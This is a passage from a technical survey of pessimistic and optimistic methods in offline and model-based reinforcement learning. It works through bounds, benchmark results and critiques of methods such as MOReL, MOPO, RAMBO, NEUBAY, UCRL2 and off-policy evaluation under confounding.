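where $T$ is the time at which the optimal policy first meets an unknown pair. With $\gamma = 0.99$, returns can differ by at most $200R_{\max}$. The bound is about $73R_{\max}$ if $T$ is 100 and $1.3R_{\max}$ if $T$ is 500, so gaps in the log matter much less if a good policy reaches them late. Kidambi and colleagues also construct environments in which every offline method loses nearly as much as a related bound allows.

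On a finite log, the bound has a further term of $4\gamma\alpha R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this term exceeds $200R_{\max}$ when $\alpha$ is above about 0.005. Nobody can verify that a neural network is this accurate. In practice, MOReL trains four networks and treats a pair as unknown when their predictions differ by more than a threshold set by hand.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) derive the set of models that corresponds to ignoring all actions missing from the log. For state-action pairs in the log, the set contains only the estimated model. For all other pairs, it contains every reward distribution between the lowest and highest possible reward, with each pair leading to an absorbing state. In the worst of these models, a pair missing from the log gives the lowest reward forever.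 MOReL treats its unknown pairs the same way, except that it keeps the known reward for the first step.

Using a HALT state can be more pessimistic than using the worst consistent model, because HALT is not a state of the real environment. Suppose nobody has tried $a_2$, and $a_1$ now gives a reward of −0.5. Since $a_2$ can lead only to $s_1$ or $s_2$, it returns at least −0.2 in every consistent model, and the agent should take it. If $a_2$ instead leads to a HALT state that gives a reward of −1 at the second step, it seems to return −1.2, and the agent stays with $a_1$.

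The reward in the absorbing state also matters. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts off simulated trajectories when they enter an uncertain region, and shows that this is equivalent to planning with an absorbing state that has a reward of 0. This is pessimistic only if the agent would otherwise have received more than 0. If ordinary steps have negative rewards, ending the trajectory early looks better than continuing.

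### Penalties for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, lower the reward gradually instead of ending the trajectory. The agent plans in the estimated model with the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is an upper limit on the L1 distance between the estimated and the true next-state distribution. If rewards are at most $r_{\max}$ in size, values are at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so an error of $u$ can raise the estimate by at most $\gamma u\, r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Setting $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ therefore ensures that no policy has a higher penalised return than its true return. Yu and colleagues see an advantage over MOReL in that the agent can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar territory.

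With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, $\lambda$ is 99, so an L1 error of 0.01 leads to a penalty of 0.99, almost the largest possible reward. Practical versions use much smaller penalties and heuristic estimates of $u$, so they lose the guarantee.

Penalties and sets of models are closely related. The lower recursion in effect subtracts a penalty equal to the estimated expected value of the next state minus its worst-case expected value. In the running example the penalty is 0.096, which lowers 0.05 to −0.046. Conversely, a penalty of $b$ guards against all next-state distributions whose expected value is at most $b$ below the estimate. If $b$ is so large that no distribution could have such a low value, the result is below the worst case, as with HALT.

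Ni and colleagues describe a second connection, based on a framework called soft robustness. The opponent may choose any next-state distribution but pays a price $\alpha$ for each unit of KL divergence from a reference model $\hat p$. Its best choice gives the agent

$$\min_{p'}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p'}[V] + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,\hat p)\Big\} = -\alpha\ln\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-V/\alpha}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[V] - \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat p}(V)}{2\alpha}.$$

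For large $\alpha$, this is the estimated value minus a penalty proportional to the variance. In the running example, the agent takes the detour only if $\alpha$ is above about 1.7.

This variance comes from the environment's randomness, so it does not shrink as the log grows. With a fixed $\alpha$ of 1, the agent would refuse the detour even if 20,000 tries had established that $q$ is 0.25. A penalty for ignorance should vanish in that case, so $\alpha$ would have to rise with the number of tries. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes MOPO's penalty as disagreement between models, which falls as data accumulate, but Yu and colleagues' implementation uses the variance that a learned model predicts, which includes the environment's randomness.

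Penalties are popular partly because they are easy to compute. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts PEVI with a method that searches for the most pessimistic value function as a whole. That method is efficient for linear problems but may not be feasible in general, whereas PEVI needs only a regression with a valid error margin for every state and action. However, *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* found PEVI highly sensitive to the size of that margin in a small example.

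### An adversarially trained model

A third approach trains the model itself to be bad for the agent. Uehara and Sun proposed the theory in 2021. Their opponent chooses from the set

$$\mathcal{M}_\xi = \Big\{p' : \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[d\big(\hat p(\cdot|s,a),\, p'(\cdot|s,a)\big)\big] \leq \xi\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the log and $d$ a distance between distributions. The limit applies to the average over the log, so the opponent can concentrate its changes where they hurt most. At a pair that makes up 1% of the log, it can deviate by up to $100\xi$, and at untried pairs it can do anything. This set is not rectangular, so the step-by-step recursions don't solve the problem exactly.

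RAMBO, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes published in 2022, is the best-known practical version. It alternates between improving the policy and adjusting a neural network model to minimise

$$\lambda\,J(\pi;p') - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ln p'(s'|s,a)\big].$$

The first term makes the model bad for the current policy, and the second keeps it close to the data.

If the policy takes the detour and the log contains 200 tries of $a_2$, setting $\lambda = 0.0003$ lowers the model's success rate for $a_2$ from 0.25 to about 0.2499. Setting $\lambda = 0.1$ lowers it to 0.232, and reaching the lower limit of 0.154 requires a $\lambda$ of about 0.74. If the log contains no tries of $a_2$, the second term doesn't depend on its success rate, so any positive $\lambda$ eventually pushes the rate to 0. A $\lambda$ that is too weak for tried actions can therefore be too strong for untried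 ones.

Qiao, Lyu and colleagues reported problems of this kind in *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (March 2026). They ran RAMBO with five values of $\lambda$ on nine datasets. On the dataset they describe in most detail, from a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, the estimated action values were similar at $\lambda$ = 0, 0.0003 and 0.005. At 0.05 and 0.1 the estimates diverged to very negative numbers, and at 0.1 the gradients exploded. RAMBO originally used 0.0003, so at least on this dataset its adversary had little visible effect on the estimated values, and its score there is weak evidence for worst-case planning.

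Qiao and colleagues' remedy, ROMI, trains the model to predict next states whose value is close to the lowest value within a distance $\xi$ of the recorded next state. Since $\xi$ is a distance between states, it directly controls how pessimistic the model is. A second component re-weights the training data so that the predictions also stay close to the real dynamics. They report that ROMI significantly outperformed RAMBO.

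The equation used to justify ROMI's first component does not hold for the set of distributions that the paper defines. The set limits the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move between two distributions, to $\xi$. The equation takes the worst case to be the average of the lowest values within $\xi$ of each next state. Suppose a robot stands one metre from a ledge, falling off lowers the value by 1, and $\xi$ is 0.1 metres. No state within 0.1 metres is dangerous, but moving 10% of the probability by one metre is also within the limit, since the average move is 0.1 metres, and it lowers the expected value by 0.1. ROMI therefore protects against a small shift of every next state but not against a small chance of a large shift.

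ROMI's values are not guaranteed to be lower bounds either. If its model generalises with a value error of up to $\epsilon_1$, Qiao and colleagues' bound allows an overestimate of up to $\gamma\epsilon_1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_1 = 0.01$, that limit is 0.99.

The table lists the models against which each method guards.

| Method | Models for tried pairs | Models for untried or unknown pairs |
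|---|---|---|
| MOReL | The estimate | An absorbing state with the lowest reward |
| PEVI | Expected next value at most $b$ below the estimate | The same, with a large $b$ |
| MOPO, read as soft robustness | Any model, at a price for deviating | The same, so the result depends on how the network generalises |
| Uehara and Sun's method | Average distance from the estimate at most $\xi$ | Any model |
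| RAMBO | Any model, at a price in likelihood | Any model, at no price |
| ROMI | Each next state shifted by at most $\xi$ | Whatever the network generalises to |

### What the benchmarks show

Most comparisons use D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated robots and other tasks. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches an expert. In 2020, Kidambi and colleagues reported average scores across 12 walking and running datasets of 64.4 for MOReL, 54.9 for CQL (a pessimistic method without a model) and 36.6 for MOPO. These numbers are now largely outdated. Ni and colleagues list 70.3 for MOPO on version 2 of the same kinds of datasets, so differences in implementation and data probably explain much of the early gap.

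Kidambi and colleagues also varied the policy that collected the log. For a one-legged hopping robot, MOReL's final return was 3,642 with data from a partly trained policy and 2,354 with the same amount of data from a random one. For a four-legged robot, the returns were 3,663 and 1,001. This fits the guarantee, since a random policy rarely reaches the states that a good policy visits.

The strongest recent evidence against pessimism comes from work that Ni and colleagues first posted in December 2025. They start with a slot machine that has two arms. In the logged data, one arm paid a reward of 1 on half of its pulls, and the other was never pulled. The agent then plays 100 rounds. If the penalty for uncertainty is large enough, it never tries the unknown arm, although that arm may be better.

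Suppose all success rates for the unknown arm are equally likely. An agent that tries it ten times and then keeps whichever arm looks better earns about 60 on average, while one that never tries it earns 50. If the unknown arm never succeeds, the ten tries reduce the return by 5. An agent that maximises its lowest possible return won't try the unknown arm even once, because in the worst case that arm never succeeds.

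Ni and colleagues' method, NEUBAY, applies this idea to robots. It trains 100 models on the log and treats them as equally likely. It picks one model at random for each simulated trajectory and trains a policy with memory to earn the highest average return, with no penalty for uncertainty. Memory lets the policy learn during an episode which model it seems to be in.

Without a penalty, overestimated values become a serious problem. A simulated trajectory of $k$ steps ends with an estimate of all later rewards, and this estimate is often too high. Discounting multiplies its error by $\gamma^k$, which for $\gamma = 0.99$ is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.08 after 256. Earlier methods usually kept simulations short to limit the model's errors. NEUBAY instead continues each simulation until the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the log, which often takes hundreds of steps.

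When Ni and colleagues stopped trajectories at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the log instead of at the maximum, the average score on the D4RL walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Pessimistic methods can also use long simulations. Ni and colleagues describe ADM-v2, a 2026 method that simulates whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps and performs well with an uncertainty penalty.

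NEUBAY achieved the best average score so far on seven of 33 datasets, with statistically significant gains on three, but it was not the best method overall. It averaged 80.1 on the D4RL walking and running datasets, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method, and 64.7 on a similar benchmark called NeoRL, compared with 73.3. On maze navigation with a four-legged robot, it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best pessimistic method that uses a model.

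Ni and colleagues tuned two settings per dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which someone who has only a log cannot do. This weakens the comparisons, but such tuning is common across the field, including among the methods they compare with.

### When pessimism helps and when it costs return

The results depend strongly on the log. Ni and colleagues count how often NEUBAY was among the best methods:

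| Type of log | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|
| Low quality | 5 of 11 datasets |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 5 of 7 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 3 of 15 |

Pessimism works well when the log closely follows a reasonably good policy, because it keeps the agent near behaviour that works and there is little to gain elsewhere. It lowers return when the logged behaviour is poor, because better actions are then likely to be among those tried rarely or never.

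Adding penalties to NEUBAY, with everything else unchanged, gives a cleaner comparison. On the D4RL walking and running datasets, a small penalty left the average score almost unchanged at 80.4, while the largest lowered it to 57.4. On NeoRL, every penalty lowered the average. The effect varied widely between individual datasets. For the hopping robot with medium-quality data, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, but heavy penalties clearly hurt performance on six of eight low-quality datasets. The best degree of pessimism therefore depends on the log, and no method here can reliably find it from the log alone.

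NEUBAY's advantage on the slot machine comes from learning during the episode, which requires memory. This explains only some of its other results. Without memory, its average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL datasets but rose slightly on NeoRL, from 64.7 to 66.8.

Ni and colleagues also prove that averaging over models can beat worst-case planning by a definite margin on a two-armed problem they construct for this purpose. But averaging needs weights for the models, and nobody has checked the weights an ensemble supplies for actions outside the log. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical. The case for pessimism is also stronger when the agent acts only once, because it cannot learn from a bad first try.

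### Choosing among policies with the same worst case

Worst-case planning can lose return without improving the worst case, because several policies may tie for the highest worst-case return and the usual algorithms pick one of them arbitrarily. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) propose breaking such ties by choosing a best-effort policy, which is one that no other policy strictly dominates. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well in every model of the set and better in at least one.

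In their example, $a_1$ leads to a rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and $a_2$ with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is 0, so all policies earn nothing. But $a_2$ is better for every other $\xi$, so only the policy that always takes $a_2$ is best-effort.

Abate and colleagues prove that every s-rectangular set has a policy that is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case. A simple way to look for one is to take all policies with the highest worst-case return and choose the one with the highest best-case return. If only one policy qualifies, it must be best-effort, because any policy that dominated it would do at least as well in both cases and so would also qualify. If there is still a tie, their algorithm compares how quickly the return changes as the model moves away from the worst or the best case.

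Tests of the method used grids with slippery ground, where the agent should reach a goal in as few steps as possible. Each direction has two actions, one that slips with a fixed probability $p$ and one that slips with an unknown probability of at most $p$. The second action is never worse than the first, but both have the same worst case. On a grid with 10,000 states, the standard tool PRISM chose the better action in 21% to 85% of states, depending on the order in which the actions were listed. A second pass for the best case raised this to 100%. In one test, the extra pass increased the running time from about 49 to 54 seconds, but on smaller grids it roughly doubled the time.

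There can be more than one best-effort policy. Suppose one action returns between 0 and 1, another returns between 0 and 0.5, and the two returns vary independently. Neither action dominates the other, so both are best-effort. The best-case rule picks the first without considering how likely a high return is.

The method also requires the actions' worst-case returns to tie exactly. If $c$ were 0.154 in the running example, both actions would have a lowest return of 0, and a best-effort agent would take the detour. At $c = 0.155$, the detour's lowest return is −0.001, so the agent stays with $a_1$ and may miss a gain of up to 0.191. Abate and colleagues leave extending the method to policies that are nearly optimal in the worst case for future work.

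## Bounding a policy's value and deciding what data to collect

A worst-case planner uses only a lower bound on a policy's return. Adding an upper bound gives an interval that can be used to judge the policy before anyone runs it. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation because the data come from a different policy.

In the running example with $c = 0.2$ and 50 successes in 200 tries, always taking the detour has an average return between −0.046 and 0.146, though a single detour returns either −0.2 or 0.8. Switching to the detour is an improvement in every model if the current policy earns −0.1, and a mistake in every model if it earns 0.2. Playing $a_1$ earns 0, which lies inside the interval, so we can't tell from the log whether the detour is better. More tries could settle this, since a total of 738 would raise the lower limit on $q$ above 0.2 if the observed share of successes stayed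 at 0.25.

### Comparing two policies in the same model

Now suppose one action in $s_2$ is worth 1 and the other 0.9. Policies A and B both take the detour, but A then takes the better action and B the worse one. A's interval is −0.046 to 0.146, and B's is −0.061 to 0.111. Subtracting B's highest return from A's lowest suggests that A could be worse than B by 0.157.

That calculation uses $q = 0.154$ for A and $q = 0.346$ for B, although both policies would run in the same environment. Within any single model, A is better by $0.1q$, which lies between 0.015 and 0.035. Comparing the policies directly therefore shows that A is better, which the separate intervals do not. This comparison is harder to compute over many steps, for the same reason that regret is.

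Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that, for single decisions, the direct interval is never wider than the one from separate intervals. They study logs whose publisher has merged different users into one record, for example to reduce the number of features. Suppose a record merges young and old users, and the log shows each of two videos to half of the users in each group. One policy shows the first video to 80% of the young and 40% of the old, and another shows it to 60% and 20%. The value of either policy depends on which users like which video, and the merged record no longer contains this information. But the policies differ by 20 percentage points in both groups, so the difference in value is 0.2 times the difference between the videos' average results, which the record does contain.

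In general, the merged data determine the difference between policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exactly when, for each action $a$, the weight

$$\frac{\pi(a|h) - \pi'(a|h)}{\mu(a|h)}$$

is the same for all user histories $h$ within a record, where $\mu$ is the policy that produced the log. If the weights differ, a longer log of the same records doesn't help.

Lee and colleagues tested this on KuaiRec, a dataset with nearly complete information on how users respond to a set of videos. They split each merged record into at most 64 groups with similar weights. This narrowed the intervals for policy comparisons by a median of 93% and established which policy was better in 57% of 144 comparisons. Splitting the records at random or by user features did so in only 4% to 5%. All of these answers agreed with the complete data, although the intervals don't allow for sampling error.

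### Evaluating a new version of a tested model

Missing coverage has the same effect as merged records. If nobody tried $a_2$, a log of any length can only bound the detour's return between −0.2 and 0.8.

Hospitals face this problem with software that alerts doctors to patients at risk. A randomised trial can show whether one version improves survival, but developers often update the software, and a new version may flag patients whom no tested version flagged. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) bound the effect of a new version using only data from the earlier trial.

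They allow for the possibility that doctors respond less to alerts from a model they trust less. Their main assumption is that, for the same patient and the same alert, a more accurate model never leads to a worse outcome. When the software raises no alert, its accuracy makes no difference. The bounds then follow patient by patient:

- If the new version raises no alert and some trial arm didn't either, the trial gives the expected outcome.
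- If the new version raises an alert and a less accurate tested model did too, the outcome under that model is a lower bound. A more accurate tested model gives an upper bound.
- Where the trial provides no bound, the lowest or highest possible outcome takes its place.

Chen and Oberst prove that nobody can tighten these bounds without further assumptions. Their simulation has four equally large groups of patients, numbered 0 to 3 from highest to lowest risk. The survival rates they specify imply the following bounds, before sampling error:

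| Model | Groups with alerts | Accuracy | Bounds on survival | True survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested 1 | 1 | 42.5% | Exact | 43.6% |
| Tested 2 | 2, 3 | 37.5% | Exact | 56.9% |
| New A | 1, 2, 3 | 47.5% | 70.4% to 82.5% | 71.1% |
| New B | 0, 1 | 62.5% | 36.1% to 62.5% | 48.1% |

New A is certain to be better than New B and both tested models, although New B predicts the disease more accurately. New B mostly alerts doctors to patients in obvious danger, for whom an alert changes little.

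The interval for New B is 26.4 percentage points wide, and 25 of those points come from group 0, for which no tested model raised an alert. Enrolling more patients in the same trial would not reduce these 25 points, but adding a trial arm that raises alerts for group 0 would. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several models that disagree about which patients need an alert. Such a trial can also check the main assumption, which is false if two models agree on some patients but the more accurate one leads to worse outcomes for them.

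### When something unrecorded influenced the choice

A log can be misleading even if it covers every action. Suppose whoever produced the log saw the weather and took the detour more often when it was dry, but didn't record the weather. The detour then looks better in the log than it would be for an agent that always takes it. This problem is called unobserved confounding, and it arises when an unrecorded factor affects both the action and its outcome.

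Without any limit on the hidden factor's influence, the log says little. The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, sets such a limit. Let $e(a,x)$ be the share of cases in situation $x$ in which the log contains action $a$, and let $e(a,x,u)$ be the same share among cases where the hidden factor is $u$. The model assumes that

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\leq\; \frac{e(a,x)}{1-e(a,x)} \cdot \frac{1-e(a,x,u)}{e(a,x,u)} \;\leq\; \Gamma.$$

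Knowing the hidden factor can thus multiply or divide the odds of the action by at most $\Gamma$. With $\Gamma = 1$ there is no confounding.

Evaluating a policy that always takes $a_2$ also requires knowing what $a_2$ would have done in the cases where the log contains another action. By Bayes' rule, the assumption means that any value of the hidden factor is between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$ times as common in those cases as in the cases with $a_2$. Suppose that $a_2$ made up half of the choices in $s_0$ and succeeded 25% of the time. With $\Gamma = 2$, its success rate in the other half could be from 12.5% to 50%. Averaging the two halves puts $q$ between 0.1875 and 0.375, so the detour returns between −0.013 and 0.175.

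This interval is calculated for an infinitely long log, so more data of the same kind cannot narrow it, but a smaller value of $\Gamma$ would. The detour is certain to be worthwhile as long as $\Gamma$ is below 5/3, so the decision depends on whether the weather could have influenced the choices more strongly than that.

For outcomes on a continuous scale, the same reasoning gives the highest possible average,

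$$Q^+ = \Big(e + \frac{1-e}{\Gamma}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Y\,\mathbb{1}\{Y \leq y^+\}\big] + \big(e + \Gamma(1-e)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Y\,\mathbb{1}\{Y > y^+\}\big].$$

The averages cover the logged cases with action $a$ in situation $x$, and a share $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$ of their outcomes $Y$ lies below $y^+$. The upper bound gives outcomes above $y^+$ the largest weight allowed and outcomes below it the smallest. The lower bound swaps these weights and puts the dividing point at a share of $1/(1+\Gamma)$. Both bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower interval is valid under the assumption.

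*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) averages these bounds over situations and actions to get sharp bounds on a policy's value, then chooses the policy whose worst-case value is highest. The method estimates the bound directly and corrects for errors in the estimated quantiles and shares, whereas an earlier method by Kallus and Zhou searches for the worst case numerically.

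In simulations with two treatments, they measured how much each method improved on treating patients at random:

| True $\Gamma$ | Standard method | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The standard method ignores confounding and does best when confounding is weak. The two robust methods received the true $\Gamma$, which nobody would know in practice. But when the true $\Gamma$ was 7, the new method beat the standard one even with $\Gamma$ set to 100.

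Hess and colleagues also used data from a stroke trial, deliberately introducing confounding by removing certain patients and then deleting the blood pressure variable. Their method found the best treatment policy and performed best at $\Gamma = 24$. They could identify that value only because the original trial was randomised.

Separate intervals are also a problem when comparing a new policy with an established one. Hess and colleagues bound the possible loss by subtracting one policy's bound from the other's. With $\Gamma = 2$, comparing the detour with itself this way gives a possible loss of 0.1875, although the true loss is zero. They describe minimising the worst-case loss against a baseline as equivalent to optimising the worst-case value. This is true of their loose bound, in which the baseline contributes a constant, but not of the actual difference. For example, $a_1$ has a higher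 worst-case return than the detour, but if the detour is the established policy, switching to $a_1$ could lose 0.175, while keeping the detour loses nothing.

Kallus and Zhou's method falls back on the baseline as $\Gamma$ grows. This is a weakness when the baseline is random treatment, as in these experiments, but it may be necessary to keep a promise to do no harm when the baseline is a proven standard of care.

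### Optimism as a rule for exploration

When an agent can collect new data, a wide interval also shows where to look. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into an algorithm called UCRL2. It works in rounds:

1. Build the consistent set from the counts so far, with an L1 ball for the transition probabilities of each state-action pair and an interval for its reward.
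2. Use extended value iteration to find the policy with the highest return in its best-case model.
3. Follow this policy until the number of tries of some state-action pair has doubled, then start the next round.

This works because of an argument that mirrors the one for pessimism. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the optimistic policy, $\pi^*$ the best policy in the true model $p$, and $J^+$ the best-case return. Then

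$$J(\pi^*;p) - J(\tilde\pi;p) \;\leq\; J^+(\pi^*) - J(\tilde\pi;p) \;\leq\; J^+(\tilde\pi) - J(\tilde\pi;p).$$

An optimistic agent's loss is at most the amount by which it overestimates the value of the policy it is about to follow. If the overestimate is small, the policy is nearly optimal. If it is large, following the policy produces data on the state-action pairs where the model is too favourable. The agent therefore collects the data it needs as it goes, whereas a pessimistic agent needs a log that already covers a good policy.

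Suppose an agent with $c = 0.2$ starts without data and uses Hoeffding's margin. If $q$ is really 0.1, the agent takes the detour about 185 times before the upper limit on $q$ drops below 0.2, losing about 18.5 in total. If $q$ is really 0.3, it keeps taking the detour and gains 0.1 each time.

The margins shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and adding them up over $n$ tries gives a total of about $2\sqrt{n}$. The total loss therefore grows much more slowly than the number of steps. Jaksch and colleagues define regret as the reward that the best policy would collect on average in $T$ steps minus what the agent actually collects. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

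$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\ln(T/\delta)},$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. The diameter $D$ is the number of steps needed on average to get from one state to another by the quickest policy, for the pair of states where this takes longest. For any algorithm there are environments in which the expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$, so the dependence on $T$ is right up to the logarithm. The constants in the upper bound are large. With 10 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 20 and $\delta = 0.05$, it exceeds the highest possible regret for the first 12 billion steps.

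A finite diameter means that the agent can recover from every mistake. Helicopter flight doesn't meet this condition, because an optimistic pilot may crash while testing a manoeuvre that looks good in the best case and cannot undo the crash by collecting more data.

The rule also misleads when no data can be added. If a log contains no tries of $a_2$, the best-case model has $q = 1$ and the detour seems to return 0.8. Suppose $q$ is really 0. An agent that keeps learning would give up after 47 failures, having lost 9.4. A fixed policy planned from the log starts with the same overestimate but gets no new data to correct it, so it would take the detour every time and lose 2,000 over 10,000 uses.

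### Using both ends while learning

Some agents must learn while others may work against them. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, give the example of a car merging into a busy lane, where another driver may react by blocking it. The agent doesn't know how the next state depends on its own actions and the other driver's.

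The RHC-UCRL algorithm chooses the agent's policy in the best-case model, assuming that the adversary responds as harmfully as possible. It then chooses the adversary's policy for that trial in the worst-case model. As a result, the agent tries any policy that might work and is tested against the worst that might happen to it. The agent must also meet a safety requirement, and the algorithm subtracts a heavy penalty for any shortfall.

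Ganguly and colleagues prove that the average regret and the average safety violation per episode tend to zero under certain conditions. But their bounds contain a factor of $C^H$, where $C$ depends on how quickly the dynamics, the policies and the uncertainty can change from one state to the next. If all these rates are 1, $C$ is about 6.9, and $C^{10}$ is about 255 million.

In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, RHC-UCRL reached nearly the maximum reward of 500 and kept its cost below the limit of 30. An earlier algorithm without the safety requirement exceeded the limit from about episode 1,000 onwards. The comparison therefore shows that the penalty works, but it doesn't show whether RHC-UCRL beats other safe methods.

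*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an agent that trains on a log and then gets a limited number of real steps to improve. It reports that the best starting policy depends on the task that follows. A policy trained to avoid uncertain regions does best if the environment stays the same, but a policy trained only for high predicted return adapts better if gravity, friction and rewards change. The paper calls the second policy optimistic, although the policy relies on the learned model's estimate rather than a best-case model.

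The paper's method, HiP3, therefore leaves the choice between them until it is online. It trains a pool of policies that balance predicted return and uncertainty differently. At each online step, a simple learning rule picks one of these policies based on the current state, and HiP3 updates only that policy. The table gives average scores over 12 D4RL datasets after 100,000 online steps.

| Method | Same task | Changed task |
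|---|---|---|
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |
| MBPO, trained online from scratch | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| Cal-QL, trained on the log first | 65.7 | 44.3 |
| AWAC, trained on the log first | 59.6 | 44.9 |

MBPO beat Cal-QL and AWAC on average without training on the log. But MBPO also learns a model, which the other two don't, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on the log. A better-controlled comparison on four of the changed tasks replaced HiP3's pool with five policies trained on fixed weightings of the two goals. The average fell from 82.1 to 62.6.

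HiP3 also tests its candidates on the new task before the 100,000 steps begin, which gives it some extra experience. Ranking the candidates from existing data instead lowered the average on those four tasks only slightly, to 78.4. HiP3's performance still drops at the start of online training, which matters if early failures have serious consequences.

### Exploring to learn a reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner explores to find out which rewards explain the expert's behavior, not to earn high reward along the way. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) describes an expert who recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. The expert may still prefer the treasure but recommend the carrot because the treasure is very hard to reach. The learner has to explore the paths to find out.

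Their learner has to travel to a state to query it. In each state it visits, it observes where its action leads and which action the expert recommends. The every-state definition of feasibility is therefore usable here, though it is nearly useless for fixed logs.

For any feasible reward, there is a reward built from the estimates that differs from it by at most

$$A_h(s,a)\,\big|\pi^E_h(a|s) - \hat\pi^E_h(a|s)\big| + \sum_{s'} V_{h+1}(s')\,\big|p(s'|s,a) - \hat p(s'|s,a)\big|.$$

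One term comes from uncertainty about the expert and the other from uncertainty about the environment. Replacing both with Hoeffding margins gives an uncertainty for each triple of

$$(H-h)\,R_{\max}\min\left\{1,\; 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ell}{n}}\right\},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $n$ is the number of visits and $\ell$ grows slowly with $n$. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, this uncertainty starts to fall only after about 180 visits.

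The algorithm, AceIRL, plans an exploration policy that reaches highly uncertain triples, collects data, and repeats this until the remaining error is small enough. Its full version also predicts how much each exploration policy would reduce uncertainty, and concentrates on regions relevant to policies that could still be optimal. The learner can ignore a large error in a state that hardly any policy can reach, because it does little harm.

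A learner that could query any state and action would need on the order of $H^5R_{\max}^2SA/\epsilon^2$ samples with uniform sampling, ignoring logarithmic factors. Lindner and colleagues prove that AceIRL matches this rate in the worst case, even though it has to travel to every state. It needs fewer samples when the expert's actions are clearly better than the alternatives. In simulations, it significantly outperformed simpler exploration strategies.

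### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Reducing the ambiguity that remains in a known environment takes demonstrations under other dynamics.

Suppose the payoff $v$ at $s_2$ and the cost $c$ are both unknown, and the expert values some randomness in its choices. We can then infer $qv - c$ from how often the expert takes the detour. An environment with $q = 0$ gives $c$, and one with $q = 1$ gives $v - c$, so together they determine both $v$ and $c$. After enough demonstrations in these two environments, demonstrations in one with $q = 0.5$ add little information.

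Villin and colleagues generalise this idea to rewards that are linear in known features. For each set of dynamics $P$, they compute an information matrix $\mathcal{H}_P$, which measures how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to changes in each part of the reward. Adding up the matrices for all demonstrations so far gives $\mathcal{H}_k$. The next demonstration takes place under the dynamics with the largest information gain,

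$$g_k(P) = \big\|\mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\,\mathcal{H}_P\,\mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\big\|,$$

with a generalised inverse where necessary. The gain is large when the expert's behaviour under $P$ depends on parts of the reward about which the learner still knows little. An agent that uses the current estimate under $P$ may then do badly, and its loss is at most proportional to $g_k(P)$. The learner therefore asks for a demonstration where the estimate could fail worst.

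The matrices depend on the unknown reward, which is why the method starts by cycling through the available dynamics. After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the largest loss under any of the available dynamics is on the order of

$$\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{n\,m},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent parts of the reward that the available dynamics can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a related measure that accounts for noise. The guarantee requires that the cycling phase take at most half of the rounds and that $m$ not be too large. If the learner simply kept cycling, the proof would give the number of available dynamics in place of $d_U$, so choosing actively pays off when many of them are redundant.

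For dynamics outside the available set, the loss has a second term that no number of demonstrations reduces. This term comes from parts of the reward that affect behaviour under those dynamics but not in any available environment. Only a different kind of data can reduce it, as with an action that never appears in a log.

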